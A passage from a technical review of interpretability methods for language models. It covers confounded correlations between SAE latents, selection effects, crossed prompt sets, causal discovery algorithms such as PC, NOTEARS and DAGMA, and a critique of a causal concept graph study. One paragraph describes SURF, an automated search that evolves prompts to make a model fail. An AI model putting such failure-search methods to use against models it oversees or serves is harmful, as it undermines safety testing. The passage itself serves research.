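The same method found a match for three common metaphors. One was between words for war and words for argument, where "attack" corresponds to "criticise". The results held in two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. The match between food and ideas was fragile. At one layer of Gemma, it was no longer significant after the researchers removed a single pair of weak vectors. The researchers also tested whether roles matched across professions, such as doctor with lawyer and patient with client. Only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions passed, possibly because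 their vectors were already so similar that other resemblances hid the pattern.

The method needs at least four concepts in each set and a matching specified beforehand, so it cannot determine whether two single concepts, such as medical topic and hedged wording, are related. Cowley and colleagues suspect that a shared arrangement makes it easy for the model to compare the two sets, but they have not shown that any later layer compares them.

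## Finding what produces a correlation

If two detectors pass all their checks and still correlate on new texts more than chance would explain, the correlation is real for those prompts and that model. But at least six processes could have produced it. These processes lead to different predictions, so researchers can often rule some of them out before intervening on the model.

### Six explanations and their predictions

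| Explanation | Example | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A topic or format drives both | Requests for advice are more often medical, and more often hedged, than encyclopaedia passages | The correlation disappears among prompts of one type |
| One concept includes the other | Every text about drug dosage is also a medical text | The narrower concept almost never occurs without the broader one |
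| The text is ambiguous | "The discharge worried her" could be about a hospital or a battery | A few words of context beforehand leave only one detector active |
| A later step uses both | Judging whether a dose is safe for a child requires the drug and the child's age | The detectors respond together more often after an instruction to judge the dose than after one to translate the same text |
| The model computes one from the other | A medical topic in an early layer leads to hedging in a later one | Changing only the topic changes the hedging score in later layers |
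| Someone selected the prompts on a score that depends on both | A collection of prompts that a model refused | The correlation changes in prompts chosen without that score |

To find links between different concepts in a document, it helps to first remove pairs of latents that respond mostly to the same token or to neighbouring ones. Jiang and colleagues found that in some of these pairs, the latents had poor labels and detected the same concept, and that in others, a single rare token activated both.

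They also provide examples of inclusion. One language model proposed concepts that occur together in the Pile, and another judged which of 1,000 texts contained each concept. Every text that mentioned specific songs or genres was about music, but only 46% of the music texts mentioned any. The share near 100% is the evidence for inclusion. The difference between the two shares reflects only how common each concept is. For example, if A is on in 600 of 1,000 prompts, B is on in 100, and the two are independent, then A is on in 60% of the prompts where B is on, and B is on in only 10% of the prompts where A is on.

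Ambiguity could explain the cluster of latents for "how" that Clarke and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, and a later step that uses both concepts could explain their clusters for phrases about amounts. A later layer can't activate an earlier one. But training strengthens whatever early layers compute that helps later layers predict the next token, so a model may learn to represent two things together because later layers use both. An instruction used to test this has to come before the text, so that it can affect how the model processes the text.

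A correlation between two concepts can have several explanations. In 5,000 internet comments, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion. A language model that read the comments confirmed most of these links, so mislabelled latents are probably not the whole explanation. But commenters may insult people when they discuss these subjects, or quote insults to condemn them, and the confirmation doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

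### Two detectors on one activation

When two detectors read the same activation $h$, their scores $f(h)$ and $g(h)$ are both calculated from that vector, so neither score can cause the other at that layer and token. Changing one score through the model requires changing $h$, and the new $h$ also determines the other score.

A medical topic can influence hedging only through a step of the model's computation. While a model processes a prompt, each activation depends only on activations from earlier layers, for the same token and the tokens before it. A medical component at layer 8 of the fifth token can therefore affect hedging at layer 12 of the twentieth token, but not at layer 8 of that token. When the model generates text, a late layer at one token can also influence an early layer at the next, because the token chosen after the last layer becomes the next input.

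A correlation within one activation can result from a causal step in an earlier layer. If a medical-topic component at layer 8 produces a hedging component by layer 12, both may remain in the residual stream and correlate at layer 14. But they would also correlate there if the hedging component had produced the medical one, or if the prompt had produced both separately.

A table with one row per prompt leaves out the layer and token at which each detector first responds. These are useful to record because the order in which concepts appear is weak evidence about whether one caused the other. The evidence is weak partly because a detector may respond late if it works poorly in early layers, even if the concept was present from the start. Even when the order is correct, the first concept may not have caused the second, since the prompt can produce both, one sooner than the other.

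### Splitting the table by prompt type

In the example with 1,000 prompts, "medical topic" and "hedged wording" have a phi of 0.19. Suppose that half of these prompts are requests for advice and half are passages from an encyclopaedia:

| Prompt type | Prompts | Medical on | Hedging on | Both on | Both expected | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice requests | 500 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 | 0 |
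| Encyclopaedia passages | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 130 | 90 | 0.19 |

Within each prompt type, the two detectors are independent. They are correlated across all prompts because prompt type is a confounder, with both detectors responding more often to advice requests. If one has responded, the prompt is more likely to be an advice request, so the other is more likely to have responded too.

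When the correlation within each type is zero, the covariance of the two on/off variables over all prompts is

$$q(1-q)\,(a_1-a_2)\,(b_1-b_2) = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.04$$

where $q$ is the share of advice requests, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the rates at which the medical detector responds to the two types, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the same for hedging. This is 40 prompts in 1,000, exactly the excess of 130 over 90. The formula also shows which confounders matter. If only one of the detectors responds at different rates to the two types, one of the differences is zero, and the mixture of types produces no correlation.

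Splitting the prompts by type can also reveal a correlation that doesn't appear when they are pooled. Suppose that among 500 prompts of one type, A is on in 250, B in 50 and both in 45, while among 500 of another type, A is on in 50, B in 250 and both in 45. Phi is 0.27 within each type. Over all 1,000 prompts, each detector is on in 300 and both are on in 90, which is the number expected if they were independent, so phi is 0.

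A measured correlation of zero within each type doesn't rule out a small true correlation. With 500 prompts, the standard error of phi is about 0.045, so a true correlation of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. Splitting the prompts into more types makes the estimates even less precise. Type may also be a proxy for another property that affects the detectors. For example, advice requests may be shorter than encyclopaedia passages and contain more question marks, and either difference could be the cause.

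Wrong labels are a more serious problem because more data does not fix them. If 20% of the prompts of each type have the wrong label, phi is 0.11 among prompts labelled as advice requests and 0.17 among those labelled as encyclopaedia passages. Someone might mistake these values for a link that remains after controlling for prompt type, even though the detectors are independent within each true type.

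### Partial correlation and joint models

Splitting the prompts by several factors at once soon leaves too few in each group. Partial correlation avoids this by fitting a straight-line effect of the factors on each score, subtracting it, and correlating what remains. For a single factor $T$, the result is

$$r_{AB\cdot T} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AT}\,r_{BT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AT}^2)(1-r_{BT}^2)}}$$

In the worked example, let $T$ be 1 for advice requests and 0 for encyclopaedia passages. Each detector correlates with $T$ at 0.436. The product of these two correlations is 0.19, the same as $r_{AB}$, so the partial correlation is zero. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the partial correlation is 0.13, about two thirds of $r_{AB}$.

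Partial correlation removes only straight-line effects. Suppose both scores are high for very short and very long prompts and low for those in between. Both scores could then be uncorrelated with length, so adjusting for length could leave the correlation between them unchanged, even if length produced all of it. Splitting the prompts into several length groups and measuring the correlation within each would work better.

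The estimates also become unreliable when there are many factors for the number of texts, or when the factors correlate strongly with one another. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose a joint model for this situation. It divides the variance of a layer's activations among a list of labelled concepts, the correct answer to the model's task, and an unexplained remainder. The calculation has three steps:

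1. Find the weighted combination of concept labels and the weighted combination of activation entries that have the largest covariance with each other. The correct answer counts as one of the labels.
2. Subtract what these combinations explain, and repeat on the rest. The resulting components are uncorrelated.
3. Within each component, rank the concepts by their weights, and credit each one only with variance that the concepts above it have not explained.

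The third step keeps a concept from scoring highly just because it correlates with a more important one. Rane and colleagues tested this on artificial images from a known causal graph, so they could calculate how much each concept contributed to a network's activations. They measured each method's error on a scale from 0 for exact recovery to 1 for complete disagreement. In the last layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22. The best alternative, which is closely related to partial correlation, had an error of 0.39 and needed about 5,000 images to match ICON. The alternative did slightly better than ICON on the network's output, which is a single number.

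Another experiment shows how correlations in the test data can mislead a probe. Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without an artificial microscope lens, so it could not have learned to rely on one. They then tested it on pictures in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the lens rose too, to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

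Under the rule for shared variance, a concept's score can depend heavily on its rank. Suppose a component of the activation is $a + b$, where the two concepts contribute equally, have the same variance and correlate at 0.6. The concept ranked first receives 80% of the variance and the other receives 20%, and a small error in the weights can change the order. A low score for hedging might therefore mean only that medical topic ranked above it.

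ICON also misses nonlinear effects and concepts left off its list. In a model that predicts age from brain scans, ICON left about 22% of the variance in the output unexplained. This suggests that it missed something, but not whether that was a concept or a nonlinear effect. Rane and colleagues describe the method as observational and recommend checking its results with other tests. In one case, ICON attributed a model's predictions of binge drinking mainly to the person's sex. To check this, they retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking did not correlate, and its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They tested ICON only on image and brain-scan models, so its accuracy on language models is unknown.

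### Selection and adjustment for a consequence

All these methods assume that the prompts were not themselves chosen by a score that depends on both concepts. Suppose that in 1,000 prompts, each detector responds to 300, and both respond to 90, as expected for independent detectors. A researcher who considers prompts without any response uninformative removes the 490 on which neither detector is active. In the remaining 510,

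$$\phi = \frac{510 \times 90 - 300 \times 300}{300 \times 210} = -0.70$$

This strong negative correlation comes entirely from the selection. Among the remaining prompts, one detector must be active whenever the other is not.

Selection can also create a positive correlation. If two scores are independent and normally distributed, keeping only the tenth of prompts with the highest sum of the two scores produces a correlation of −0.71. Keeping both the highest and lowest tenths produces a correlation of +0.53. A researcher might choose the second design to get clear cases with and without a behaviour, for example very cautious medical replies and replies that are neither cautious nor medical.

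Automated searches for failures also produce selected collections. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SURF, a program that searches for prompts that make a model behave inappropriately, such as by writing code for someone who didn't ask for it. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each from a random combination of up to five properties. Another model scores the replies from 0 to 100 for how badly they fail. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and draws their properties more often in the next round. This is useful for finding failures, but the search itself may be why some properties occur together in the final prompts. Measuring how they correlate in ordinary use requires prompts sampled without regard to the score.

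The same error can happen during analysis, when researchers adjust for a consequence of both concepts. Suppose a model adds a disclaimer to its reply whenever the prompt is medical or hedged, and these properties are independent and each occurs in 30% of prompts. The replies with a disclaimer are then exactly those to the 510 prompts of the earlier example, where phi is −0.70. The partial correlation given the disclaimer is also −0.70. So adding control variables can make the answer worse. For this reason, anyone who adapts ICON to a language model should also leave the model's reply off the list of concepts.

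Adjusting for a step through which one concept influences another can hide a real effect. If a medical topic leads to hedging only through a representation of risk, adjusting for a "risk" score could remove the correlation even though the topic influences hedging.

It is safest to adjust for factors that do not depend on the concepts, such as a randomly chosen prompt template. Labels that people assign after reading the text are riskier. If annotators call a text "health advice" whenever it is medical or cautious, the label is a consequence of both concepts, even though it exists before the model runs.

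### Crossed prompts

A crossed prompt set avoids many of these problems by varying each concept while holding the other fixed. It has four groups of equal size: medical and hedged, medical and plain, non-medical and hedged, and non-medical and plain. The two concepts are then independent in the prompts, so any remaining correlation between the detectors must come from the model, the detectors, or some other difference between the groups.

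In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why such prompts are necessary. They imagine a translation model whose training data mentions only male doctors and no men in other professions. One of its neurons determines whether a Spanish translation uses the masculine article "el". If the neuron responds to "doctor", the model may be choosing the gender from the profession, which would be a bias. If the neuron responds to "male", the model is only expressing the person's gender. Because the two concepts always coincide in the data, analyzing similar texts can't show which interpretation is right, so researchers need to test the model on sentences about female doctors and about men in other professions.

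Suppose the hedging detector's average score at a late layer is 0.2 for plain non-medical prompts and 1.4 for plain medical ones. Both groups are worded plainly, so the medical topic may be activating the model's representation of hedging. But the detector itself may respond to medical topics, so it has to pass its own checks first. The medical prompts might also contain more rare words or numbers, so it helps to write the prompts in sets that differ only in the intended concept.

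Paraphrasing a prompt can show whether a result depends on the exact wording. To test the failures that SURF had found, Murray and colleagues wrote 20 paraphrases of each prompt and sampled 100 replies to each paraphrase. The failures were only slightly less common than with the original prompts. Paraphrasing crossed prompts in the same way would help separate the effect of the concept from the effect of one phrase.

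Crossing isn't always possible. A text about drug dosage is always medical, so the fourth group, non-medical texts about dosage, is empty. Other combinations are possible but strange, and a model may handle them differently from ordinary text. Also, changing the prompt from non-medical to medical changes many activations at once. If the hedging score rises, something about medical prompts raises it, but the internal "medical topic" representation may not be involved.

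### A stock phrase in Tulu 3

Jiang and colleagues used crossed prompts to investigate a correlation in the training data of the language model Tulu 3. Tulu 3 was made by further training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of prompts and replies, which its developers published. The researchers ran 10,000 of these examples through a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and compared the SAE latents active in the prompts with those active in the replies.

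Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompts correlated with latents for "hope" in the replies. In the examples, many replies to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which explained the correlation. Jiang and colleagues found that the developers had instructed the model that generated these examples to use the phrase. A language model that searched the same data for correlations did not find this one.

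So far, the correlation had been found only in the training data. Jiang and colleagues compared examples with and without the phrase and identified five features of the prompts that might trigger it in the trained model. They then wrote new problems that varied these features. Some had several numbered parts, some had a single part, and some had a single part with its information in a list. They combined these formats with a named character, an unnamed character or no character, and wrote both coding and mathematics problems.

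Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a character. Coding problems of this kind also triggered it to some extent, so the subject did not have to be mathematical. Single-part problems without a character triggered it less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another model built from the same base, never used the phrase.

The style of problem and the phrase are correlated for different reasons in the data and in the trained model. In the data, the examples had both a certain style and an instruction to use the phrase, so the style and the phrase occurred together without one causing the other. In the trained model, the style does have a causal effect, since changing it makes the phrase appear more or less often. More generally, Murray and colleagues describe how developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour,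 and how a model can learn to connect that behaviour with incidental features of the collection. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the question "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer.

The phrase also appears in *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the model, in an evaluation prompt that includes an instruction to end answers to mathematics problems with the phrase. A model could use the phrase on that evaluation just by following the instruction, so a test for a learned habit has to use prompts without that instruction.

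The new problems changed the prompts rather than the activations, so they do not show which internal representations produce the phrase. They also do not show directly that the model learned the habit from training examples containing the phrase, although the comparison with Llama makes this likely. A direct test would be to remove the phrase from the training data and train the model again. Murray and colleagues establish the causes of other failures in Tulu 3 with experiments that remove training data.

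## Inferring a causal graph from recorded activations

Splitting prompts by type works when researchers already suspect a particular confounder. Causal discovery algorithms attempt more, inferring a causal graph from a table of observations. Here the table has one row per prompt and one column per detector. An arrow from "medical topic" to "hedged wording" would mean that setting the medical score to a new value changes the hedging score. The algorithms in this section infer such arrows without changing any scores, by combining recorded data with assumptions about how the data arose. Activations violate most of those assumptions.

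### Three graphs with the same correlations

Let A be medical topic, B a representation of risk, and C hedged wording, each with a variance of 1. Suppose that A and B correlate at 0.6, B and C at 0.5, and A and C at 0.3. Because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the partial correlation of A and C given B is zero. Three different graphs fit these numbers perfectly:

| Causal graph | Setting A also changes | Setting B also changes | Setting C also changes |
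|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | B and C | C | nothing |
| A ← B ← C | nothing | A | A and B |
| A ← B → C | nothing | A and C | nothing |

If the effects are linear, raising A by 1 raises C by 0.3 in the top graph and doesn't change C in the other two. But all three graphs imply that every pair is correlated and that A and C are independent given B, so no independence test can distinguish them, however many prompts are used. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class.

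In a fourth graph, A → B ← C, by contrast, A and C are independent overall but become dependent given B, like the medical and hedged prompts that shared a disclaimer in the previous section. This pattern is called a collider, and independence tests can detect it.

The PC algorithm, which Spirtes and Glymour published in 1991, builds a graph from such tests:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove a link if its two variables are independent, either outright or given some set of their neighbours, and record that set.
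3. Find each pair that shares a neighbour B but has no link of its own. If B was not in the set recorded for that pair, point both arrows at B.
4. Orient any other link whose opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

With the three variables above, PC removes the link between A and C and leaves the other two links without arrows. A fourth variable can determine their directions. Suppose that D, the mention of a child, also raises risk and is unrelated to medical topic. A and D are independent but become dependent when we condition on B, so PC draws arrows from both to B. The link between B and C must then point to C, because the opposite arrow would make A → B ← C a collider, which the tests have already ruled out.

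Each arrow depends on earlier tests being right. With 300 prompts, a test at the 5% level misses a partial correlation of 0.1 nearly 60% of the time, which makes PC remove a real link. Even with perfect tests, the data determine the graph only up to its equivalence class unless one makes further assumptions (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021, *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*).

### Fitting all the arrows at once

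Other methods score candidate graphs and look for the one with the best score. They usually consider only directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. There are 25 DAGs for three variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten, so checking every graph soon becomes impossible.

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the search with an optimisation problem. Their method, NOTEARS, assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. The weights form a matrix $W$, in which $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$. For a table $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, the method solves

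$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{2n}\lVert X - XW\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(W) = \operatorname{tr}\left(e^{W\circ W}\right) - d = 0$$

The squared term measures how badly the causes predict each variable, and the $\lambda$ term pushes weak arrows towards zero. The constraint rules out cycles. $W \circ W$ contains the squared weights, and the diagonal of its $k$-th power adds up all walks of $k$ arrows that end where they started. The matrix exponential sums these over every length $k$, dividing by $k!$, so $h$ is zero only if there are no such walks.

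For example, if two variables have arrows of strength 0.5 in both directions, then $h = 2\cosh(0.25) - 2 \approx 0.063$. If either arrow has strength zero, $h$ is zero. NOTEARS penalises $h$ until it is almost zero and then deletes weights below a threshold. Zheng and colleagues guarantee only that the method reaches a stationary point, which may not be the best graph.

Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, use a different penalty:

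$$h_s(W) = -\log\det(sI - W\circ W) + d\log s$$

The DAGMA penalty applies only to matrices for which the largest absolute eigenvalue of $W \circ W$ is below $s$. For these matrices, it too is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. With $s = 1$, it is 0.065 for the two-variable example, almost the same as the NOTEARS penalty. The two penalties differ much more for long cycles, because DAGMA's logarithm divides the contribution of walks of length $k$ by $k$, while NOTEARS divides it by $k!$. For a weak cycle through ten variables, the NOTEARS penalty is about 360,000 times smaller, so an optimiser can easily fail to remove the cycle. Bello and colleagues also report that the DAGMA penalty is about ten times faster to compute.

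Both penalties force a choice between A → B and B → A, but they are zero for either one, so the choice depends on the prediction error.

### Arrows that follow the scale of the scores

Reisach and colleagues show what this means for two variables. The graph A → B leaves all of A's variance unexplained, plus the part of B's variance that A cannot predict. With a correlation of $r$, the squared errors of the two graphs are

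$$\text{A} \to \text{B}: \; \operatorname{Var}(A) + (1-r^2)\operatorname{Var}(B) \qquad\quad \text{B} \to \text{A}: \; \operatorname{Var}(B) + (1-r^2)\operatorname{Var}(A)$$

The arrow in the graph with the smaller error always runs from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one. Suppose A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 4, and their correlation is 0.5. The errors are 4 for A → B and 4.75 for B → A, so the fit gives A → B. Multiplying A by ten changes only the units in which its influence on B is measured, but it raises A's variance to 100. The errors become 103 for A → B and 79 for B → A, so the arrow reverses.

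Detector scores have no natural units. Doubling the length of a concept vector doubles its scores, and an SAE can double a latent's strength and halve the length of its direction vector without changing the reconstruction. Variance also depends on how often a latent is active. A latent that is active at strength 1 on 5% of prompts has a variance of 0.05, and one that is active at the same strength on 30% has a variance of 0.21. If the two correlate, a least-squares fit will draw the arrow from the rarer latent to the more frequent one, regardless of what the model computes.

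This problem went unnoticed partly because researchers tested the algorithms on simulated data. In such data, each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. Reisach and colleagues measured the share of directed paths that lead from a lower to a higher variance. A share of 0.5 would mean that variance carried no information about direction. The share averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed common practice, but was only 0.57 in a real dataset on protein signalling. NOTEARS did very well on the simulated data, but far worse after Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to a variance of 1. A simple baseline, which sorted the variables by variance and regressed each on the ones before it, matched NOTEARS on the original simulated data.

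PC does not have this weakness, because rescaling a variable doesn't change the usual independence tests. Some other methods can also determine the direction of arrows that the equivalence class leaves open. DirectLiNGAM, which does not depend on scale either, can determine every arrow if effects are linear, the noise is not normally distributed and there are no hidden common causes. If the noise is normal instead, the data can still determine every arrow when the noise variances are equal or known. The noise variances of detector scores are unknown, so anyone who fits a graph to them by least squares should at least repeat the fit on standardised scores and discard the arrows that reverse.

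### What the algorithms assume about activations

The most troublesome assumption is that there are no hidden common causes. Bello and colleagues state it as independent noise terms, which stand for everything left out of the causal model. In a language model, the prompt influences every activation, and a graph of a few dozen detectors leaves out most of what the language model computes from it. In the previous section's example of 1,000 prompts, the type of prompt produced the whole correlation between medical topic and hedging. If prompt type isn't one of the columns in the data, PC keeps a link between the two detectors, given enough prompts, and a least-squares fit is likely to draw an arrow between them.

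The problem is worst when all the scores come from one activation, because any arrow between them then wrongly implies that one causes another within that layer. Scores from several layers are a better starting point, because researchers can rule out arrows from a later layer to an earlier one within the same pass. This settles the direction of many arrows but does not remove the hidden causes.

The algorithms also rely on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph requires it, and not because effects happen to cancel. Suppose that medical topic directly raises hedging by 0.3, but also raises "textbook style" by 0.6, and each unit of textbook style lowers hedging by 0.5. The total effect is 0.3 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0, so PC would remove the direct link. Reisach and colleagues note that faithfulness can't be tested, and that exact cancellation is unlikely when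 effect sizes are independent random draws. But training does not draw a model's weights independently, and a later layer can learn to cancel what an earlier one added.

A related failure occurs when one score is an exact function of another. If the medical score fully determines a risk score, risk doesn't vary once the medical score is known. Hedging is then independent of risk given the medical score, so PC removes the link between risk and hedging even if risk produces the hedging. Such near-exact relations are plausible because a model processes a prompt without randomness, though one detector rarely captures everything that determines another.

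Within a single pass over a prompt, the order of the layers rules out cycles, but a table with one score per prompt discards this order. A medical topic represented at one token can lead to hedging at a later token, and as the model writes, the hedged words can lead it back to a medical caveat. The scores averaged over the text therefore influence each other, which a directed acyclic graph cannot represent.

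The assumption that latents affect each other linearly also fits language models poorly. Suppose A and B are independent latents, each active half of the time, and a third latent C is active when exactly one of them is. C has zero correlation with either, so a linear fit produces a graph with no arrows, even though A and B together determine C.

SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active add a dependence between latents. If exactly $k$ latents are active on every input, their on/off values always sum to $k$, so each latent's covariances with all the others must add up to minus its own variance. With 256 equally frequent latents, the average phi is only −1/255, or about −0.004. The effect is larger when a fixed number of latents are active within a small group. For example, if exactly two of four equally frequent latents are active on every input, the average phi among them is −0.33.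 The states of any 255 of the 256 latents also determine the state of the last one. An independence test that conditions on many latents can therefore detect a dependence that comes from the SAE's rule rather than from the language model.

An arrow between latents can also run from a broad concept to a narrower one, as in the graph that Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) build in *When Trees Are Not Enough*. They accept a set of parents only if the parents are usually active when the child is, the parents together resemble the child's contribution to the activation, and the child still improves the reconstruction. They compare whole sets of parents because joint activation, similar directions and redundant latents can each suggest a false link between a single parent and child. Even if such a graph correctly places "drug dosage" under "medical topic", raising one latent may not change the other.

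### Causal Concept Graphs in GPT-2 Medium

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, applied causal discovery directly to SAE latents to learn which concepts interact while a model works through a problem. They ran GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 24 layers, on questions from ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with unstated steps) and LogiQA (logic problems). They averaged the layer-12 activations over all tokens in each prompt, then trained an SAE with 256 latents, exactly 13 of which were active per prompt.

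For each dataset, they took the 64 most frequently active latents and fitted a matrix $W$ to the latents' strengths $C$ by minimizing squared error plus penalties on the weights and on cycles. They attribute the cycle penalty to DAGMA, but the formula is the trace exponential from NOTEARS. The resulting graphs had 226 to 260 arrows.

Each graph came from 300 prompts, which is little data for 4,032 possible arrows. Even if the 64 latents filled every active slot, each would be active in only about 61 prompts on average. The strengths were not standardised, so the arrows may reflect differences in variance. Since all 64 scores come from the same averaged activation, none of them could have influenced another at that point.

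To test the graphs, Meherab and colleagues defined an "ablation effect" for each latent $i$. Let $D_i$ be the latents to which $i$ has an arrow with a weight above 0.01. The effect is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}\Big\lVert\, [CW]_{j}\big|_{c_i=0} - [CW]_{j} \Big\rVert_1$$

Here $[CW]_j$ is the regression's prediction for latent $j$, the sum of $c_k w_{kj}$ over all latents $k$. Setting $c_i$ to zero removes one term, $c_i w_{ij}$, and leaves the rest unchanged. The formula therefore simplifies to

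$$\Delta_i = \lVert c_i\rVert_1 \times \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i} w_{ij}$$

which is the latent's total recorded strength times the average weight of its outgoing arrows. Calculating it doesn't involve running GPT-2 again. If an arrow were backwards, or came entirely from a confounder, $\Delta_i$ would be just as large. An arrow that came from a chance correlation would also count, in proportion to its weight.

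By contrast, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an ablation that sets groups of latents to zero during the model's own computation and measures how the next-token probabilities change.

Meherab and colleagues report their main result as a Causal Fidelity Score. They took 20 latents with many outgoing arrows and 20 random ones, divided the effect of each chosen latent by the effect of a random one, and averaged the ratios. The score was 5.65 for latents chosen from the graph, 3.38 for those with the highest variance, 2.48 for those with the strongest activations, and 1.03 for random choices. Over 15 runs, with five random seeds per dataset, the differences were highly significant. This shows that the gap recurs with new seeds, but it doesn't show that the arrows are correct.

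Much of the gap could come from the random latents in the denominator. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that these often have no outgoing arrows, which makes their effect zero. To avoid dividing by zero, they replace any effect below 0.001 with 0.001, and they cap each ratio at 10. If half of the random latents had no outgoing arrows and the other half had the same effect as the latents chosen from the graph, the score would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. This is close to the reported value, even though latents with many arrows would have no larger effects than other latents with arrows.

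The random baseline is also hard to reconcile with this formula. If half of the latents had no outgoing arrows, two random latents would reach the cap about a quarter of the time, and their average ratio would be at least 2.5, not 1.03. Meherab and colleagues call 5.65 a lower bound, because without the cap some ratios would be larger. They also suggest making the comparison cleaner by drawing the random latents only from those with outgoing arrows.

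Removing the penalty on cycles lowered the score to 4.2, which they interpret as evidence that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. But the penalty may also change how many latents have no outgoing arrows, which alone would change the score.

They acknowledge several limitations. The model is linear and uses one layer, and they have tried it only on GPT-2 Medium. The comparison methods are simplified, and the one named after ROME, a technique for locating facts in a model, ranks latents by variance instead of using ROME's procedure. A probe could tell the datasets apart perfectly from the latents, possibly because of the prompts' format. Because of a calculation error, they could judge only by eye whether their SAE reduced correlations between latents. They also report near-zero word counts for the LogiQA prompts, whose text is stored in separate fields, so it is unclear how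 much of each problem GPT-2 received. They advise readers to treat the graphs as partial evidence.

### Identifiability and paired texts

The three graphs at the start of this section illustrate how a quantity can remain undetermined even with unlimited data. A quantity is identifiable if any two hypotheses that give it different values predict different data. The correlation between A and C is identifiable from the recorded scores, but the effect of A on C is not.

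The variables may not be identifiable either. Joshi and colleagues explain that an autoencoder reconstructs activations just as well after any invertible mixing of its latents, as long as the decoder undoes the mixing. One solution might have separate latents for speech and music, while another blends the two across both latents. Sparsity rules out many of these mixtures, but feature absorption shows that it can also favour a wrong one. An arrow between two blended latents has no clear meaning, so the variables have to be identified before the arrows between them are inferred.

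More varied data can help with both, provided researchers know the source of the variation. Suppose they rewrite prompts to change only the medical topic. If risk and hedging also change, A → B → C is the only one of the three graphs that fits. Choosing more medical prompts from the same collection would not distinguish the graphs, because under A ← B → C those prompts would also contain more risk.

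Weaker information can be enough to identify the variables. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not all, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three of five. The method subtracts one text's final-layer activation from the other's. If the model represents concepts linearly, everything the texts share cancels out, leaving only the changes.

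A sparse shift autoencoder then reconstructs these differences with as few concept changes as possible, which can separate two concepts. Suppose that only the medical topic changes in some pairs, only hedging changes in others, and both change by different amounts in the rest. With one direction for each concept, the three kinds of pair need 1, 1 and 2 directions, or 4 in total. If a blend of hedging and medical topic replaces the hedging direction, a change in hedging alone needs the blend minus some medical topic, and the total rises to 5. The correct solution is therefore the sparser one. If both concepts changed in every pair, each solution would need two directions per pair, and sparsity would not distinguish them.

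Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the changing concepts, up to their order and scale, under four assumptions:

- The model represents concepts linearly.
- The directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the activation has dimensions.
- The changes in the data span every combination of these concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in all the others, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

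The concepts may still correlate. They only have to change separately some of the time.

Experiments with Gemma 2 2B measured how well the learned directions matched known concepts, with 1 as a perfect score. On pairs of words that differed in one of two correlated concepts, the method scored 0.90. An SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on large general datasets, scored 0.58, and a linear probe with access to the labels scored 0.77. When only one concept varied across the dataset, the method's advantage over the Gemma Scope SAE was much smaller, at 0.91 against 0.86.

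The advantage was also small on some natural datasets. For texts about refusal, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61, while the probe reached 0.90. The theory assumes one latent per changing concept, but the experiments used as many latents as the activation has dimensions, because nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues do not claim that their method is better than SAEs in general. The method can supply better variables for a causal graph, but it does not infer the causal links between them.

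Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, use differences in a model's behaviour in place of paired texts. They imagine a model that judges from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, and its answer for accountants depends on gender. This gives four groups of behaviour. They assume that for each concept, there are two groups between which changing that concept alone is necessary and sufficient to switch the behaviour. In simulations with two concepts that satisfied this assumption, their method scored 0.91 to 0.99 for matching the true concepts, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 for an ordinary autoencoder. They acknowledge that the assumption can't be verified for a real model whose concepts are unknown.

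### Stating the claim, or testing its usefulness

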